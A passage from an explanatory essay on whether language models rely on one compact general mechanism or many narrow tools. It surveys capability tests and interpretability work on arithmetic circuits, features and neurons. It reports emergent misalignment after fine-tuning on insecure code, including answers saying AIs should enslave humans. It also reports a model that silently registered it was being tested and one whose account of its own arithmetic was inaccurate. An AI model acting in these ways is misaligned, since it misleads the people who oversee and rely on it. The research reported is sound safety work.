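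These proofs didn't exist when the model was trained, so it could not have produced them just by retrieving finished answers. But mathematics is among the subjects that developers reward most heavily in training, so the proofs are stronger evidence of how far a model can go within a familiar kind of task than of how well it does on unfamiliar ones.

Models have done less well on tests of ordinary work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. Two of them did match a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the models fell short of a high standard but were not generally unable to do the work.

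In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method. People had recently found a good one that neither model had seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the better model's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the other's achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so we can't tell whether they could have invented it.

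If one mechanism accounted for most of the ability in both mathematics and research, a system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis ought to be a better researcher than this. That is some evidence against a compact algorithm, but the gap could also arise because mathematical results are easier to check. A computer can check a formal proof, so a system that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed within 100,000, and the checker will identify the correct proof. Nobody has a checker for good judgement about which finding matters. The same mechanism could therefore produce excellent results in mathematics and mediocre ones in office work.

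Reliability on easy questions is uneven too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on one try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. By Yudkowsky's rough test, a learner with shallow patterns should fail in just this way.

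However, random mistakes could produce the same drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors at random, would get five answers in a row right about 86% of the time. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. A person with excellent reasoning and poor eyesight would make similar mistakes. So the exam is good evidence that the models' abilities are uneven, but it doesn't show whether their reasoning consists of one mechanism or many.

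### The shallow mind that proves a theorem

In 2021, before any of these proofs, Yudkowsky conceded to Ngo that a shallow mind might prove a famous conjecture. His example was the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers, and he imagined that aliens would save the world if we sent them a machine-readable proof of it. In his and Ngo's record of the exchange, the machine would memorise a vast number of proof patterns by practising against itself, without ever understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this would work.

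The concession makes it hard for anyone who shares his view to count the 2026 proofs as strong support for a deep, general mechanism. If shallow minds would produce such a proof half as often as deep ones, seeing the proof only doubles the odds in favour of a deep one. The proof itself doesn't help much either, because a proof checker accepts a valid argument whether it came from a single insight or from millions of discarded attempts. Alpöge's first version ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and a version posted five days later needed only 76,000. So the first version's length was a poor guide to how short a proof could be, and it would be a worse guide to the mechanism that found it.

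The concession also doesn't show that the models are shallow. Yudkowsky was describing a machine built for mathematics, whereas models like Claude also write software, translate and answer medical questions. Pretraining may have given them shallow patterns for all those subjects, as he thought it had given GPT-3, but this explanation requires more patterns as the models cover more subjects and produce better results.

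Ngo pointed out that he had meant a different kind of mind, one that understands mathematics *more* deeply than people do and perhaps understands little else. A system can also be deep without being broad. It might have one compact method for proving theorems that is useless for chemistry, and its proofs would look no different from those of Yudkowsky's shallow mind.

To tell these minds apart, a tester could limit the number of attempts, since the success rate of a shallow mind that depends on search should fall more than that of one that depends on understanding. The tester could also invent a branch of mathematics with unfamiliar rules and see how much practice the system needs. Success there wouldn't show whether the same mechanism helps outside mathematics. Testing that would require an experiment like the one with Snake, on a learner whose earlier training hadn't covered the other subjects.

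## What has been found inside trained networks

A proof looks the same whichever kind of mind produced it, but engineers can also examine the artificial network that wrote it. They can read every weight, record every number the network computes on the way to an answer, change any of those numbers and run the network again. Neuroscientists cannot do all this with a living brain. It is harder to work out what the numbers mean.

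Researchers first look for patterns in the network's internal activity, such as a group of numbers that rises whenever a text mentions Texas. A network can contain information it never uses, so they also alter the activity or set parts of it to zero (*ablation*) and see what happens to the answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of activity that tend to go with one recognisable concept, and found some for Texas that became active before the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the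 model does go through Texas, but the researchers also found a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin, which means that two mechanisms were producing the answer.

These methods can also find things that aren't there. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. If you test 10,000 spots and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, you should expect about ten false alarms. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many influential methods, including some that alter the network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against definite alternatives. Research on small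 networks that do arithmetic comes closest to that standard.

### A network that adds by turning a dial

On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. This is called addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorized those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right.

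The method it had learned treats each number as an angle. On the 12-hour clock, each hour is *w* = 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are −0.5 and −0.87 for 8, and −1 and 0 for 6. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb* = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

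sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* · cos *wb* + cos *wa* · sin *wb* = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

The angle with that cosine and sine is 60°, which is two o'clock. To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*). The right answer scores 1, and its neighbours score 0.87.

With 113 numbers around a single dial, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's 1 to distinguish reliably. The network therefore uses five dials that turn at different speeds. One step moves the hand 14/113 of a turn on the first dial and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If the five scores count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the number next to it about −2.

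Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this account. When they deleted the five frequencies from the network's calculations, its performance fell to chance, and when they deleted all the others, it improved slightly. Replacing the network's output with a weighted sum of five cosines reduced the error on unseen sums to about a fifth of what it had been, which probably would not have happened if the account were wrong.

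The network has more than 200,000 weights, but its method can be written in a few lines. This is the clearest known case of a network learning a compact algorithm through training, although the algorithm, like a pocket calculator's, isn't general.

The order in which training found its solutions also fits poorly with the claim that search by small steps finds simple mechanisms first. The network memorised answers first and learned the compact method later, and when Nanda and colleagues trained without a penalty on large weights or similar pressure against overfitting, it didn't generalise at all. The late jump in accuracy is an example of grokking, and Ruthenis compared the arrival of general intelligence to it. But the trigonometric method had been strengthening gradually inside the network before the jump. Accuracy rose sharply when the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers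 that had been interfering with the method.

### Pizzas and logarithms

A slightly different network may solve the same problem in another way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) trained networks much like Nanda's and found that many of them used a method called the Pizza. To add 8 and 6 on a clock, the method takes the midpoint of the straight line between them. That point lies in the direction of 7 from the centre, and doubling 7 gives 14, or 2 on the clock. The method gives no answer for 12 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction.

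A single Pizza is therefore unreliable, and the networks often ran several imperfect copies at once. Pairs that cancel out on one dial may not cancel out on another. Which method a network learned depended on its width and on how strongly it used attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, and a small change in either could switch the method.

Whether these are two algorithms or one depends partly on the level of detail. *The Clock and the Pizza* treats them as different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they are versions of a single abstract method, in which each dial narrows down the possible answers and only the right answer fits them all. It also describes an earlier finding that simple networks without attention used every available frequency, while transformers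 used far fewer. So two networks can share the same abstract algorithm and still need descriptions of very different lengths.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained to multiply modulo a prime does so by adding exponents. Multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms, and modular arithmetic has its own version of logarithms. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting from the zeroth, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. To multiply 4 by 5, which are the fourth and fifth powers, you add the exponents to get 9. The powers repeat every six steps, so the ninth power equals the third, which is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 4 × 5 = 20, and dividing 20 by 7 leaves 6. Earlier researchers had found networks that seemed to need every frequency for multiplication, which suggested a less orderly method than the one for addition, but this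 was a result of how they had analysed the networks. Analysed in terms of exponents, the network's numbers fall into a few clean frequencies.

So a large model that looks like a tangle inside may still contain a compact method. Goodman's point about green and grue applies to interpretability too, since what looks simple depends on the vocabulary the researcher uses.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that a diffusion model that generates pictures of numbers does modular addition with periodic features and the same trigonometric identities that transformers use.

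### How language models add

Researchers have given seemingly incompatible descriptions of how general-purpose language models add. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), several mid-sized models represent numbers on a kind of spiral and add them with a version of the clock method. Activity in the model grows with the size of the number along one direction and cycles along others, repeating every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found what its subtitle calls a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each apply a rough rule. One might favour answers in a certain range, and another might favour answers with a certain ending. For example, a neuron listed in the paper's appendix most strongly promotes the answers 5, 005 and 05. No neuron can add on its own, but their combined effect usually favours the right sum.

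Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. One set of features estimates the total at about 92. Another set acts as a lookup table, mapping the final digits 6 and 9 to a sum that ends in 5. Together these give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

This method does not involve carrying a one. If the rough estimate is off by less than 5, the last digit is enough to determine the exact answer. When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described carrying the one, as a school textbook would, so its explanation can't be relied on to show how it adds.

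The three accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A spiral with a direction for size and a circle that repeats every ten numbers contains the information that Haiku's two sets of features use. On a dial with ten positions, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, the same direction as 180°, where 5 is. A researcher could describe that step as trigonometry or as looking up 6 + 9 in a table, and someone who examined neurons one at a time would see many rules about what range a number falls in or how it ends.

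Researchers still disagree about whether the model works out all hundred pairs of last digits with one formula or learns them as separate entries. The features that Lindsey and colleagues found look more like separate entries, but the studies examined different models, and a formula could produce a feature for 6 + 9. So far, there is better evidence for a compact way of representing numbers than for a compact way of combining them.

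The method is also impractical for large numbers. To add two 20-digit numbers this way, the model would need to estimate the total with an error of less than 5, which is nearly as hard as finding the exact answer. A model can avoid this by writing out the sum column by column, but then it is using a different procedure.

### Good predictions from a patchy interior

A network that adds correctly has at least found some way of adding. In harder subjects, researchers have trained networks that predict very well but found no sign in them of the short law that generated the data.

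In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. Newton's law of gravity generates all such orbits, so the network might have learned something equivalent to that law. To test this, the researchers trained it a little further to output the force acting on a planet. A few examples should have been enough if it had organised its knowledge around Newton's law, but the forces it predicted were badly wrong. When a program searched for the formula that best fitted them, it found a different, meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems.

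Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict this result, because it concerns agents that achieve long sequences of goals, and this network only predicted. But the result doesn't prove that the network's interior is patchy. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses about eighty years before Newton published his law, and he predicted their positions well without any formula for force. A network could likewise predict well with a compact rule and still fail this test, which checks for a different rule.

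*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) supports part of that objection. When the researchers trained a transformer to predict positions as continuous quantities rather than tokens, and added noise to its training data, it learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, so that it couldn't fit a curve to a long stretch of orbit, it learned to represent forces. Vafa's network may therefore have been patchy because of how it was trained. Even so, these results count against inferring a compact law from good predictions, since the predictions were excellent in both cases.

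*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic. The researchers used pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each picture by turning the coordinates of every point into a colour. The researchers then used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures. One bred network draws a skull, and changing a single weight can open the skull's mouth or close one of its eyes while leaving the rest intact. The network trained by gradient descent draws nearly the same skull, but changing its weights smears the picture. They call this a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network has split one idea into disconnected pieces, and entangled because ideas that should be separate interfere with each other.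 They suspect that large models have the same problem.

The comparison proves that two networks can give the same output while working very differently inside, but it is much weaker evidence about large models. A network trained on a single picture of a skull gets no evidence that mouths open. The bred network descended from networks that had drawn many other pictures, and people had chosen among them at every step. A language model is trained on a huge variety of text, which rewards it for representing ideas separately when they vary independently.

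*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, offers evidence against the entangled half of the hypothesis. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things had started with one idea and extended to related ones. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

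Cammarata stresses that the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two. They are also weaker evidence about fracture, because every neuron could have a single clear job while a hundred of them, scattered through the model, each did a fragment of the same job.

### Parts that serve many tasks

A network may also reuse one part wherever it is useful, rather than learning separate fragments. The 6 + 9 feature that helped Haiku add 36 and 59 appears in surprisingly different contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the end time of a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in a list of academic references, where the model worked out that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began.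 When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model wrote 1998 instead.

Training probably never rewarded the model for dating a polymer journal by addition, but the model does so with a part that it also uses for sums. This is the sort of reuse that the argument from broad competence depends on, but on a tiny scale. The part, a tool in the terms of the toolbox account, contains one line of the addition table. Some other mechanism, the composer, has to identify the problem as addition and select the numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave that mechanism for future work.

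Other shared parts are just as narrow. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name John both when the subject is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is John the Evangelist. The model uses this neuron for both computer security and theology, but only to produce the name.

Circuits for different languages have more in common. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In the parts of the circuit that looked independent of language, 20 of 27 features were active in all three cases. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. They had to turn the new features up to six times their normal strength, so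 the match isn't perfect. Haiku also shares more of its features between languages than a smaller model does, and the difference between the models is largest for languages that use different alphabets.

This last result is the most encouraging for the compact account. The larger model shared more machinery across languages, whereas if greater size only added tools, one might expect it to have more room for separate French and Chinese machinery. Still, finding the opposite of "small" is the same task in every language, but the argument is about tasks as different as rocketry and law.

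A general composer would presumably have to plan, and Haiku plans when it writes verse. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it activates features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it starts the second line, then writes that line to end with the chosen word. Lindsey and colleagues inserted a different planned word in a sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found such plans in only about half the poems they studied, though their tools may have missed some. They haven't shown that the model uses the same mechanism to plan anything else.

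Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the best candidate for something shared by nearly all of a model's deliberate reasoning. According to its summary, relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Claude has a small, privileged set of representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. The paper also introduced a tool for reading intermediate concepts, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) have since improved.

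A composer could operate in a workspace of this kind, but many separate processes could also share a workspace that does no computation itself. To count as a compact general algorithm, the shared part would have to do most of the processing, and according to the summary, much more of the processing happens outside it.

### Whether skills come apart

If a model did most things with one mechanism, it should be hard to remove a single skill, or to keep one and discard the rest. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried the latter in *On the Creation of Narrow AI*, hoping to make small, specialised models.

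They ran into two difficulties, the first in training a narrow model from scratch. In an artificial problem where complicated skills build on simpler ones, a network sometimes had to train on a wide range of tasks to learn one narrow skill in a reasonable time, because the simpler tasks helped it learn the harder ones. So a narrow model may need broad training even if its final skill uses only part of what it learned.

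The second difficulty is extracting a skill from a large model that already has it. The researchers found that skills weren't neatly confined to parts they could keep or delete. Even so, deleting parts of the large model could work better than training a small model from scratch to copy it. The researchers also experimented with extra training that concentrates the wanted skill in some parts of the network and removes unwanted skills.

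The second difficulty does not necessarily mean that skills share one mechanism, because a skill can be spread across a network without sharing parts with other skills. If the pages of two novels were shuffled together, removing half the pile would damage both stories, even though no page belongs to both. The partial success of deletion suggests that skills in these networks are scattered and also overlap to some extent, which is consistent with both accounts.

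A similar problem arises when researchers try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget facts useful for hacking. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Those other researchers had only lowered the models' scores on a test, and hiding a fact is an easier way to do that than erasing it. The failure is in the method of removal, so it doesn't tell us whether the knowledge was inseparable from anything else, as Ruthenis claims skills are.

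### When bad code leads to bad character

Narrow training can have broad effects on what a model is inclined to do, which is separate from how much it can do. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. A second copy was trained on similar code, but in its examples the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class. This copy didn't change in the same way. Since its code was just as insecure, the first model's broader change must have come from something about the intention behind the code.

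In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers found a feature inside such models that is associated with morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Turning it up made a normal model misbehave, and turning it down made a misaligned one behave better.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing bad code, can start behaving badly on other subjects too. They used models trained on subjects such as harmful medical advice. To get a model to give bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned to behave badly in general. This general change fitted the training examples better for its size than the narrow one, and it held up better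 when the researchers disturbed the weights.

A plausible explanation is that a model trained on many novels and online arguments already represents what a malicious adviser is like, so becoming one only requires strengthening that representation. Being malicious only about medicine requires the same change plus a condition about when to apply it. Shone and Dunlap compared models before and after such training and found that it reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining, which fits this explanation.

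So gradient descent can produce a broad change rather than a narrow one because the broad change is simpler, as a bias toward simple functions would predict. This is the closest analogue in current models to a narrow reward producing a broad result, but it doesn't carry over to competence. A single internal change can make a model malicious about chemistry because it only has to alter which of its possible answers the model gives, but it can't supply chemistry the model never learned. The change is also small only relative to what the model learned in pretraining, which could be a compact algorithm or many separate tools.

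### How much of a large model anyone can explain

All these findings come from the parts of models that researchers have managed to understand. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They also studied the model, Haiku, indirectly, through a substitute that only approximately reproduces it. Researchers using this method first identify readable building blocks and then trace how these interact (Anthropic, 2025). For Haiku, the building blocks were 30 million features in the substitute.

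Published circuits will tend to look tidier than the rest of the model, because a short chain such as Dallas, Texas, Austin is easier to trace and diagram than a result produced by 5,000 weak influences. The published evidence could also be biased the other way, if a general mechanism is so abstract that nobody has recognised it, as with the logarithms in modular multiplication.

The return to studying single neurons in late 2026 has made models look more readable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, predictable units that can be explained concisely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of those neurons are related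 to the fact.

A description can be readable without being compact. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more active neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
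|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

If each neuron could be described in ten words, a full explanation of how the largest Gemma model chose one token would run to nearly three million words. That fits the toolbox account better than the compact one, but it isn't decisive. A circuit without loops needs repeated copies of the same operation, and a count of active neurons doesn't distinguish those copies from thousands of different operations. Telling them apart would require sorting the neurons by what they compute and counting the kinds.

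The laboratories have largely stopped aiming for that sort of complete account. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems by December 2025, as Smith, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly aimed to understand fully how models work by breaking them down into parts. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may reveal less and less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

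*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the newer tools, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. The method trains one copy of a model to describe a piece of activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. A better reconstruction indicates that the description captured more of the activity. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this, which is very useful for an auditor. However, the descriptions give the model's conclusions without showing whether it reached them through one general procedure or several hundred special ones.
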